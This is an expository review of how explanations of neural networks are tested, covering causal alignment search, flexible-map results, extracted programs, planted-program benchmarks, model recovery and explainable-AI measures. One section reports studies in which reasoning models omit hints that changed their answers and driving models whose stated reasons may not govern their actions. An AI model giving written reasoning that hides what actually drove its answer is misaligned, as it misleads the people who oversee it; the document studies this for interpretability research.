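In trained networks, a variable is often spread over many units that also carry other information. Suppose one unit holds the wall signal plus the goal signal, and another holds the wall signal minus the goal signal. Copying either unit would disturb both signals, but the average of the two units is the wall signal. Researchers can find such mixtures by rotating the coordinates used to describe the network's state. Distributed alignment search, published by Geiger and others in 2024, learns a rotation by adjusting it until swaps in the new coordinates change the network's output as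 the program predicts.

For a network trained on the task with two pairs, no direct match was found between variables and sets of units, but a rotation was enough to match the program. This is good evidence that the program describes something in the network if the rotation revealed a structure that was already there. But the search trains the map to produce a high score, so a sufficiently flexible map might score highly even if the network had no such structure.

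### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass tests of this kind. They used networks small enough for a computer to list the possibilities. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. We can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Like A and E, these two methods give the same answers by different steps.

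The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. For each of two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues first searched the network for places where swaps gave the predicted results. They found 159 alignments with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm.

They also tried the opposite order, which many researchers use. They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that produce the right answers when everything else is removed, and then tried to interpret each neuron as a logical operation. They found 85 circuits that made no mistakes, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

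In further experiments on logical operations, they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 when they started with an algorithm, and from 38 to 910,000 when they started with a circuit. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

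These counts partly reflect a strict definition of disagreement. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in where they place it. Someone who wants to know whether a runner works like A or E may not care which of two neurons carries the goal signal. But two different algorithms also passed in the same network, so a perfect score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. The networks were also tiny, with only two inputs, which allows few distinct tests. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why.

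One response they discuss is to accept many explanations, as long as each predicts and controls the network well enough for its purpose. Another is to prefer the explanation with the fewest parts, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. They also suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving any part of the network out of the explanation.

### When the map does the work

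A more general problem appears if we allow any reversible map between the network's numbers and the program's variables, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences or digital images can.
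- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- At every layer, some setting of the numbers leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The maze shows roughly why this is possible. Suppose a layer of the runner's network contains enough information to identify the whole window. A complicated map could identify the window, look up the answer to "is it the goal?" and store it as a separate value. After a swap, the map could set the layer's numbers so that the runner turns left whenever E predicts a left turn. E would get a perfect score even if the network had never tested for the goal, because the map would perform that test itself.

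Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible maps, which were themselves neural networks, worked almost perfectly in every layer. They even scored over 80 percent on untrained networks with random weights.

One experiment used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduced two people and then had one give something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm first determined the order in which the names appeared. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. Yet flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, none of which could do the task. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so this result goes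 beyond what the theorem covers.

Learning a map isn't always possible in practice. In the task with pairs, an algorithm that copied the first object stayed at about 50 percent, even with a flexible map. In the language task, maps trained on one set of names failed on sentences with different names, as a map that worked only as a lookup table would.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. If a map lets us control the network exactly as the program predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the program in a minimal sense. But they don't think every such program is a good explanation, because a good one should also help us predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too.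 They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variations of a task.

This requirement is useful for the maze. We could learn an alignment in one set of mazes and test the swaps in mazes with different layouts. An alignment that still works there is less likely to be a lookup table. But we lose some of what the third standard was supposed to provide, since two programs with different steps might predict new behaviour equally well.

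### Simple maps can mislead too

Allowing only simple maps excludes lookup tables but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a runner's network has a signal $w$, which is 1 if there is a wall ahead and 0 otherwise, and a signal $g$, which is 1 if the goal is ahead and 0 otherwise. The runner turns left if $w$ is above 0.5. Nothing in the network uses $g$, so the runner works like A. If we copy $g$ from a run with an empty cell ahead into a run with the goal ahead, $w$ stays at 0 and the runner goes forward.

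Now let

$$e = 1 - w - g$$

which is 1 for an empty cell and 0 otherwise. We can describe the network by $e$ and $g$ instead of $w$ and $g$ without losing any information, because $w = 1 - e - g$. However, copying $g$ now means keeping $e$ fixed instead of $w$. When the goal is ahead, $e$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. After the swap, both are 0, so $w$ becomes 1 and the runner turns left. E passes this test and every other possible swap, although the runner works like A and the map involves only addition and subtraction.

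Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit for the task with two pairs. It computes the final answer in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. A change of variables makes it pass as a circuit that compares each pair and then compares the results. They still count this as an implementation in the minimal sense, but say we might not want to explain the circuit's success that way.

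In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues find the same problem in real language models. A parasite feature joins two directions in a network's internal space that are not causally connected when the network runs normally. One direction distinguishes the inputs, like $g$, and the other changes the output, like $w$. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

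One test used a rule that no competent model of English should follow, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. With this map, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb.

Their other example is harder to dismiss because other researchers had proposed the rule as a plausible account of how a model adds. When we add 27 and 64, the units add up to more than 9, so we carry a one to the tens and get 91. If the model uses this rule, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map for the language model Llama 3.1 8B that gave this kind of result. But when they removed the two directions that the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing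 two random directions had about the same effect. They also made the carry signal shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would require.

Removing a part of the runner is another good test of E. If a runner works like E and we disable its goal test, it then works like program B and turns left in front of the goal. In the network with the unused $g$, we can set $g$ to 0 and leave $w$ alone, and the runner still steps into the goal. The test isn't decisive for every network because, as Sutter and colleagues point out, other parts can sometimes compensate for a missing one. But a program that passes the swaps, depends on parts that the network needs and keeps working in new mazes has much better support than one with only a high score.

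### Reading a program off the network

Researchers can also try to extract a program from the network, rather than propose one and look for it there. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud and colleagues did this with a system called MIPS, using small recurrent networks they had trained on 62 simple tasks such as adding binary numbers. MIPS simplified each network and replaced its continuous internal states with a limited set of whole-number codes, which turned it into a finite-state machine. It then searched for short formulas that reproduced the machine's transitions and wrote them as Python code.

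MIPS found working programs for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without using the networks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 did not. The comparison with language models is now mostly of historical interest, but the method still matters for explanation because the network's internal states help determine the program.

Extraction can still give the wrong steps. The machine's table contains the states and transitions, but not how the network calculates each transition. A runner without memory has only one state, so its table lists an action for each input. A and E give the same table, so a search for a short formula would rank A above E however the network worked. To find out how the network calculates the action, we would still have to examine the signals within a single step.

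A program that kept every such signal would be exact but useless as an explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is formally an interpretation of itself. An extracted program has to leave things out to be readable, so someone has to check that it omits the right things.

### Response times and brain recordings

We can't usually copy a value from one moment of a person's or animal's thought into another, so psychologists use indirect evidence about internal steps, such as response times. In 1966, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether another digit was among them. Each additional memorised digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response. The increase was about the same whether the answer was yes or no, so he concluded that people compare the new digit with every memorised digit, one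 at a time, even after finding a match.

People's answers alone could not support this conclusion, because the answers would be the same if people stopped at the first match. But James Townsend showed in the 1970s that a process that compares all the digits at once, and slows down when there are more of them, can produce the same pattern of times. Timing can therefore rule out some programs but may leave several that predict the observed times.

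Brain recordings can test a program's intermediate values more directly. Jagadish and colleagues give the example of a prediction error, the difference between the expected and received reward. Many programs that learn from experience calculate it at each step. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that the firing of certain dopamine neurons in monkeys closely resembles a prediction error. The neurons fire more after an unexpected reward, at about their usual rate after an expected one, and less when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

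A matching recording shows that a signal carries the right information, but the brain may not use the signal for the task. In Geiger and colleagues' account, part of a system represents something only if it carries the information and the system uses it. The goal signal in the runner's network meets only the first condition, because the network doesn't use it. Showing that a signal is used requires an intervention, which neuroscientists can sometimes carry out. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats when an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue they would normally have ignored, which is what we would expect if the neurons provide an error signal for learning.

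### What an agent says about its own reasons

Some agents now write out their reasoning before they act. This text may be plausible but unfaithful, where faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. The text may therefore not reveal the agent's program, though reading it seems much easier than finding the program in other ways.

One way to check is to add something to the input that affects the answer and see whether the model mentions it in its written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. These models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current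 ones.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a related test to eight models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers built about 5,300 test examples by removing one object, such as a backpack, from a picture with image-editing software. They measured how much the probabilities of the answers changed and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Explanations sometimes left out objects whose removal changed the probabilities a lot and mentioned objects whose removal changed them little.

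Explanations that the models wrote after answering were more closely related to these effects than reasoning they wrote beforehand. The test measures whether an explanation mentions the influential objects, not whether it influenced the answer, which only reasoning written beforehand could do. The test is also somewhat noisy, as the researchers found that the edit and its description were correct in 88 percent of the 141 examples they checked.

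We can test whether the written reasoning influences the action by changing the reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) describes this test for self-driving cars. The car's model writes a description of the scene, a reason for its next move and a short decision, and then produces a path. If we replace "keep in lane" with "turn right", the path should turn right. If the car keeps to its lane, the model has based the path at least partly on something other than its stated decision. This works like copying a value between runs, except that we don't have to search for the variable because the model has written it down.

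Foutter and colleagues consider this test impractical to use directly in training, so they train a second model to check whether the scene, the stated reasons and the path are consistent. They acknowledge that a model could pass every consistency check and still choose its path without using the stated reasons. Separately, a person compared 200 driving examples from before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted paths often became more accurate even when the reasoning hadn't improved or didn't fit the scene, so better driving is weak evidence of more faithful reasoning.

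The model trained for consistency scored 4 percent higher on the paper's measure of faithfulness than the best existing approach, and 18 percent higher than a model trained only to reduce errors in the path. It was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model to artificially altered scenes with rare events. This greater responsiveness is evidence about how the car responds to changes in its surroundings, but it doesn't show that the response depends on the written reasons.

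Even a successful change to the text leaves some of the program unknown. Suppose a maze runner writes "The cell ahead is not empty. It is the goal" before going forward. We replace the second sentence with "It is not the goal", and the runner turns left. The runner clearly used the text, and E predicts the turn. But the runner could also have inferred a wall ahead from the altered text and then followed A.

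## Do explanation methods recover the program when it is already known?

Researchers can test an explanation method by writing a program, building an agent that runs it, and giving the method only what it would normally receive, such as a record of actions or the network's weights. They then compare the program the method returns with the one they wrote, which is called the ground truth. They can't make this comparison for an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows what program it follows, if it follows one at all.

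This design tests a method rather than a single explanation. If a method often returns program C for runners we built to follow program A, we have reason to doubt the method when it returns C for a runner we didn't build.

### What counts as recovering a program?

Suppose we plant A in four runners and the method returns four different programs. One is A reworded as "go forward if the cell ahead is not a wall, otherwise turn left". The other three are B, C and E.

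| Returned program | Same text as A | Same behaviour on all inputs | Same cells read | Same intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | No | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The method's success rate is 0 percent if we compare texts, 50 percent if we compare behaviour, 75 percent if we compare the cells read (only C fails) and 25 percent if we compare steps. Comparing texts is too strict for most purposes, because a harmless rewording counts as a failure. Comparing cells is too lenient, because B passes. Comparing behaviour tests the second standard of correctness and comparing steps tests the third, so a researcher who claims that a method finds an agent's internal steps needs the results in the last column.

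### Networks compiled from programs

The most direct way to plant a program in a neural network is to compile it, which means calculating the weights from the program instead of training them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this for transformers. It compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. One example program calculates, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each letter as "x" or not and then averages the marks. The layers of the compiled network pass along 14 numbers at each position. Twelve encode the input, and the other two hold the mark and the average. An experimenter therefore knows where every intermediate value is and can check whether an explanation method finds it.

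In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them into transformers, and trained a second network to write each program from the transformer's weights. On 1,000 new programs, this network reproduced the exact text 26 percent of the time and the behaviour 73 percent of the time. In almost half the cases, it wrote a different program that did the same thing. In one such case, one program took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative numbers with zero. The number was never negative, so the results were the same.

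Such equivalents are common in this language. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the data set, about 60 percent gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5 percent had an exact duplicate. Thurnherr and Riesen also note that two different programs may compile to the same weights, in which case nobody could tell from the weights which program was compiled.

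Success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones, which are much less tidy. Tracr stores each variable separately, and most of the weights are zero. Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge that trained weights are dense and unstructured, and that their decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it can decompile. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks more realistic by training them to represent the same variables with fewer numbers, so that variables had to share numbers.

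For InterpBench (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues trained ordinary transformers so that swapping internal values changes the output as a known program predicts, while swapping values in parts that correspond to nothing in the program leaves the output unchanged. The resulting weights look more like those of other trained networks than compiled weights do, and the experimenter still knows which part does what. The guarantee is slightly weaker than with compilation, because training controls what each part contributes but not how the part computes it.

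### Training on a program's answers doesn't plant the program

*Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) gives good reasons not to treat a known program as the ground truth for a network trained on examples from that program, although doing so would be much easier. The paper studies three standard algorithms for graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Breadth-first search visits all the points one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path until it can go no further, then backs up. Bellman-Ford finds shortest routes by repeatedly updating the distance to each point.

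Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford into graph neural networks, which update every node in a graph at once. They also trained networks of the same type on these two algorithms and depth-first search, using examples that showed the intermediate steps as well as the answers. On problems larger than those in training, the trained networks averaged 95 percent accuracy for breadth-first search, 87 percent for Bellman-Ford and 12 percent for depth-first search.

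Saldyt and Kambhampati then measured how closely the trained networks followed the intended algorithm. They tested how well each network predicted the algorithm's intermediate states, and compared its attention (the weights that determine which points pass information to each other) with what the algorithm requires. For breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, the predictions were good only in the first few steps, and the attention was only slightly similar at the start and then diverged. Overall, they found no strong relationship between how accurate a network was and how faithfully it followed the algorithm, though they show this in plots and give no correlation coefficients.

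Two further results support the same conclusion. Networks that never saw the intermediate steps did at least as well on average, scoring 99 percent on breadth-first search and 90 percent on Bellman-Ford. When Saldyt and Kambhampati continued to train the compiled networks, which began with a perfect solution, average accuracy fell to about 81 or 82 percent. Evidently, training can lead a network away from the intended algorithm even when the network starts with it.

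The measures may exaggerate how unfaithful the networks are. Saldyt and Kambhampati note that a network could track which points it has visited in a form that its output layer translates badly. The standard design also has no natural place to add up distances, so a network trained on Bellman-Ford may have had to use another method. But both points support the warning about ground truth. A maze runner trained on A's moves might end up working like A, like E, or like the runner that adds up points for every wall. A benchmark that counted A as the right answer could then mark a correct explanation as wrong.

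Saldyt and Kambhampati mention a case in which researchers found a method that transformers had likely learned in place of the correct one. The task is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The correct method goes through the string and switches between "even" and "odd" at each 1. *ALTA*, an earlier study by Shaw and colleagues, found that trained transformers behaved as if they added up the 1s and then checked whether the total was odd, which does not work for all string lengths.

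### Hidden functions and industrial controllers

In other benchmarks, the explainer chooses inputs to a hidden function and sees the outputs. In FIND (2023), Schwettmann and colleagues asked language models to investigate functions on numbers and text by proposing, testing and revising hypotheses. Some functions had a small irregular region, such as a formula that changes within one interval. The models often described the overall behaviour correctly but missed local details, and they failed to describe nearly half of the functions accurately. Someone who proposes B for a runner that follows A makes the same kind of mistake. MAIA, a successor from 2024, experiments on image networks, and its developers tested it partly on artificial neurons they had built to respond to particular things.

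The closest test to the maze method comes from industry. Power stations and water plants use programmable logic controllers, small computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. Plants often lose a controller's source code but keep records of its inputs and outputs. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) ran 47 controller programs written by other people for 4,000 steps each and gave a language model a summary of each record. The model wrote a candidate program and could revise it after seeing where the program's outputs differed from the record, with at most three checks. Chang and Khan then compared each candidate with its hidden program on three kinds of record.

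| Record | Average agreement per step | Exact match throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model worked from | 96.5% | 43 of 47 |
| New random inputs | 94.1% | 25 of 45 |
| Inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour | 83.2% | 12 of 47 |

Judged by the first row alone, the method recovered 91 percent of the programs, but only 26 percent still matched on the designed inputs. One candidate, for a pulse generator, fell from perfect agreement to 13 percent. Most of the errors were in branches that the original record had never exercised, such as B's treatment of the goal. When Chang and Khan added one record of designed inputs for 31 of the programs and started again, the number of exact matches on a new designed record rose from 1 to 20.

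They also ran an older method that builds a state machine from the record without a language model. It did as well as the language model on the original record, matching 97 percent of steps, but it matched only 40 percent on new random inputs.

Because the 47 programs were public, the language model might have remembered them. Chang and Khan changed the behaviour of ten programs, kept their original names and repeated the test. The candidates agreed with the altered programs on 98 percent of steps and with the originals on 41 percent, so the model was working from the record. Any benchmark of published programs needs a check like this. But agreement in behaviour doesn't show how many candidates went through the same steps as the hidden program.

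### Model recovery

Psychologists routinely run a version of this test. In "Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data" (2019), Robert Wilson and Anne Collins recommend that researchers check their method on simulated participants before they use it to compare models on real ones. The researchers simulate data from each candidate model, fit all the candidates to every simulated data set, and count how often they select the true model. They record the results in a table called a confusion matrix, with one row for each model that produced the data and one column for each model they could select.

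For A, B and C, we put a runner in one state at a time, record one action, and reset it. The runner takes the action its program requires 90 percent of the time and each of the other two actions 5 percent of the time. We choose the program that matches the most actions, breaking ties at random. In the first experiment, we use only states from corridors that bend to the left. In the second, we add two states from mazes that include goals and right bends. In one state the goal is directly ahead, and in the other the way ahead is blocked and the right side is open.

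| Planted program | Corridors: A wins | B wins | C wins | Added states: A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 33% | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| B | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7% | 90% | 3% |
| C | 33% | 33% | 33% | 7% | 3% | 90% |

In the corridors, recovery is no better than chance however many actions we record, because the three programs always match the same actions. Recording two more actions in the added states raises recovery to between 86 and 90 percent, and it would be perfect if the runner made no mistakes.

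Researchers need to plant every candidate program. Suppose a search settles ties by returning the first program it found, and it always finds A first. In the corridors, it would return A whichever of the three was planted. A researcher who planted only A would report perfect recovery, even though the data contain no evidence for A over B or C.

Wilson and Collins also recommend reading the table in the other direction, to find how likely the winner is to be the true model. If A, B and C are equally likely beforehand and A wins in the second experiment, the probability that we planted A is $86/(86+7+7)$, or 86 percent. In the corridors it is only 33 percent. Adding E would lower both probabilities whatever maze we used, because a method that prefers short programs would return A every time we planted E.

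*Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (Zhou, Nagy and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to five models of how people learn melodies. The models range from one that stores only repeated notes to one that builds two libraries of reusable programs, one for the current melody and one for all melodies. On simulated data, the comparison identified the true model between 68 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the model, and its errors tended to favour one flexible model. A narrow win for that model on human data is therefore weaker evidence than an equally narrow win for another model.

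### Cognitive models that a language model writes

Model recovery is straightforward with five candidates but harder when a language model writes hundreds of new ones, as in several recent systems. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents one such system, DisCo. Its language model writes short Python programs that predict people's choices in tests of planning, learning and memory. Each program has a few parameters, such as a learning rate, that DisCo fits to each person. DisCo scores programs by the Bayesian information criterion, which falls as predictions improve and rises with each extra parameter, so a lower score is better.

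DisCo has two safeguards, the Validator and the Cleaner. The Validator rejects programs that use random numbers or information they shouldn't have. One rejected program raised the value of the option the person had just chosen before predicting that choice. When Kwon and colleagues removed both safeguards in one version of the planning task, the average score improved from 221 to 158, but they suspect that some of the improvement came from programs that cheated in this way. The Cleaner looks for parameters that hardly vary between people or that rise and fall together, and has the language model remove or merge them. For example, if a program uses two parameters only by multiplying them together, neither value can be worked out from the choices.

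The Cleaner therefore helps make the parameters within one program identifiable, but it doesn't test whether a different program would explain the choices equally well. That problem appears when Kwon and colleagues compare DisCo with GeCCo, an earlier system that also uses a language model to write cognitive models. For the planning task, DisCo's program kept the standard assumption that people mix habit with planning ahead, in proportions that differ from person to person, and added a tendency to switch after a failure. GeCCo's program had neither the explicit mixture nor the tendency to switch. When the researchers fitted both systems' valid programs to all of each test participant's choices, the average scores were 384.9 for DisCo and 384.6 for GeCCo (lower is better). When they fitted the programs to the first half of the choices and scored them on the second, DisCo did better, 221 to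 232, though GeCCo's scores varied widely. Which account of planning fits better therefore depends partly on how the researchers divide the data.

In the learning task, people choose among three options, and the best one changes every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's best program explains them by how quickly people forget the value of options they haven't chosen, and it scores better (70.3 compared with 76.1, where lower is better). Kwon and colleagues use the program to predict that when the best option changes, people should switch to the new one more slowly the longer they have left it unchosen. Testing this prediction would be a good way to distinguish the two explanations.

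Neither safeguard can replace a recovery test. To run one, we could simulate people who differ only in how they react to good and bad outcomes, run the whole search on their choices, and count how often it returns a program about forgetting. If it often did, DisCo's result on real people would be weak evidence that they forget.

This works only if a known program generates the simulated participants. Jagadish and colleagues suggest simulating participants with Centaur, a large model trained on human behaviour from many experiments. This could help researchers try out experiments cheaply, but nobody knows what program Centaur follows, so we couldn't check whether a search had recovered it. Jagadish and colleagues also advise against treating such models as ground truth.

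### When there is no short program to find

All these tests plant a program that the method could in principle return. Most of the planted programs are short, like the hand-written scripts used to test ROTE, and they often come from the same language that the method searches, as with the artificial mistakes of LeGris and colleagues. A method might recover every planted program and still return one for a trained network that contains none.

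In a student project, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang first trained a small language model to recover 11 known programs from 100 examples each. The recovered programs gave the right output on 91 percent of new cases on average, and five were right every time. They then applied the method to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had asked whether to buy various houses. The resulting program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from a school (they give no unit). It matched 87 percent of Gemini's answers.

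Tey and Jiang conclude that the model applies a rule with these thresholds. The 11 recovered programs give some reason to trust the method when a short rule exists, but no evidence that Gemini has one. Gemini might instead weigh the three numbers against each other, and a few thresholds could still match most of its answers. The requirement that a house not be too close to a school also looks odd and could easily be an accident of the sample. Tey and Jiang acknowledge that real language models may behave in ways that no short program can express.

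The missing control is a set of agents that we know have no short rule. One way to build them is to assign actions at random. There are about $2^{1585}$ ways to assign three actions to 1,000 different windows, but fewer than $2^{201}$ programs of up to 50 symbols at four bits a symbol, so almost no random assignment can have a program that short. But this control is too easy to pass, because any program that fits part of a random assignment will fail on the rest.

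A better control would behave much like a runner with a real rule. Suppose two runners each agree with A 95 percent of the time. The first follows A but makes a random mistake on 5 percent of its moves. The second follows A except in 5 percent of windows, chosen at random, and in each of those it always takes the same action, which differs from A's. A is the right explanation of the first runner, apart from noise. It only approximates the second, and no short program covers the exceptions. A method that treats every mismatch as noise would return A for both with equal confidence. Testing each window several times separates the runners, because the second makes the same exceptions every time. The runner that adds up points for every wall would be a useful third case, because its exceptions occur mostly in crowded windows, as they might in a trained network.

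A method passes if it returns A for the first runner and if its output for the other two shows that A is an approximation and leaves some systematic behaviour unexplained. Sutter and colleagues used a similar control when they tried their flexible maps on untrained networks.

A method with a good recovery rate can still return many false rules if it also returns programs for controls, the agents that have no short program. Suppose a method returns a short program as the agent's rule for 90 percent of the agents that have one and for 80 percent of those that don't. If half of all trained networks contain a short program, only 53 percent of the returned rules would be real. If the method returned a program for only 10 percent of the agents without one, 90 percent of the rules would be real. But even at that lower rate, half of the rules would be false if only one trained network in ten contains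 a short program, and nobody knows how common such networks are.

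## What do the evaluation measures of explainable AI show, and where do they mislead?

An ordinary trained network has no planted program to compare an explanation with, so researchers need other ways to judge the explanation. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable, has produced many measures for this. Researchers designed most of them for networks that classify pictures or text, but we can apply them to programs too. A good score may mean that the program describes the network correctly, or only that it is short or that people find it convincing.

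### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process behind a decision, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation gives the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible kind.

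Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. (Experimenters who planted the program are an exception.) Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against comparing explanations with correct answers, since an explanation must reflect the model's mistakes. In the maze, a program that always takes the best route is a poor explanation of a runner that gets lost.

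An explanation can also help users make better decisions without giving the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and so would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

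They similarly warn that when researchers call a model inherently interpretable, as the maze papers do with programs, they are making a claim that has to be tested. We can read program A without knowing whether it describes the network.

#### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions that existing tests of faithfulness rely on, and set them out for others to examine. Each assumption fails for at least one maze runner.

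The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers who use fidelity to measure faithfulness rely on this assumption. Programs A and E are a counterexample, since they always choose the same action but by different steps. Under the assumption, a method that correctly returned A for a runner that works like A and E for a runner that works like E would count as unfaithful, because it explained identical behaviour in two ways.

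The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A runner that works like E goes forward when it faces an empty cell because its first test succeeds, and when it faces the goal because its second test succeeds. The two windows differ in one cell and the action is the same, but the reason is different.

The linearity assumption is that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. A runner that works like C breaks it, because a wall on the right matters only when there is also a wall ahead.

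#### The case for grading

Researchers often show that an explanation method is unfaithful by finding a single counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some input and every method will eventually fail. They propose grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by region of the input space. For the runner that adds up points for every wall, it is more useful to say that A is a good explanation in windows with few walls and a poor one in crowded windows than to call A unfaithful.

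Their argument doesn't apply to every agent, because a simple runner might follow program A exactly. Grades also need a scale. If a runner works like E, A matches all of the runner's actions but describes the wrong tests, so a single grade would hide the difference between the second and third standards of correctness.

### What researchers evaluate

In "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations into three kinds. In an application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in their real work, as when an engineer uses program A to repair a maze runner. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as predicting the runner's next move. A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a score, such as program length, and involves no people. It is the cheapest, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most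 appropriate for kinds of model that studies with people had already validated.

An engineer's success can be good evidence about the runner's internal steps if the repair depends on them. For example, if she adjusts the part A identifies as the wall detector and the runner starts turning at walls again, she has intervened on those steps. Her success shows little about how the runner works if she uses A only to decide when to switch it off.

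*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that had introduced explanation methods over the previous seven years. One in three evaluated its method only with anecdotal evidence, and one in five tested the explanations with users. The review also identified twelve properties that a full evaluation should cover. Here is what each would require of a program that explains a maze runner.

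| Property | Question about the program |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Is it faithful to the network? |
| Completeness | How much of the runner's behaviour does it cover? |
| Consistency | Does the method give the same program for the same runner each time? |
| Continuity | Do slightly different inputs get similar explanations? |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why the runner turned left rather than going forward? |
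| Covariate complexity | Does it use features that people understand, such as walls? |
| Compactness | Is it short? |
| Composition | Is it clearly laid out? |
| Confidence | Does it come with accurate probabilities? |
| Context | Does it suit the user's needs? |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know or believe? |
| Controllability | Can the user adjust it or ask it for more? |

Program D, which always goes forward, could do well on several of these properties and still be wrong about every turn. Coherence can favour the wrong program, because people would probably find A more natural than E even when the runner works like E.

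Researchers also test the same property in different ways. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series classifiers, measures coherence by whether different explanation methods agree. Agreement is weak evidence if the methods share a bias. In the left-bending corridor, several searches that all try short programs first could return the same wrong program.

*EXCODER* also warns that anecdotal evaluation lets researchers pick examples that merely look plausible. The maze papers do better in one respect, since they report accuracy over many pieces of behaviour. But the 2023 paper uses only three pictures from a single program to show which cells were responsible for an action, and it does not test whether those cells affected the network.

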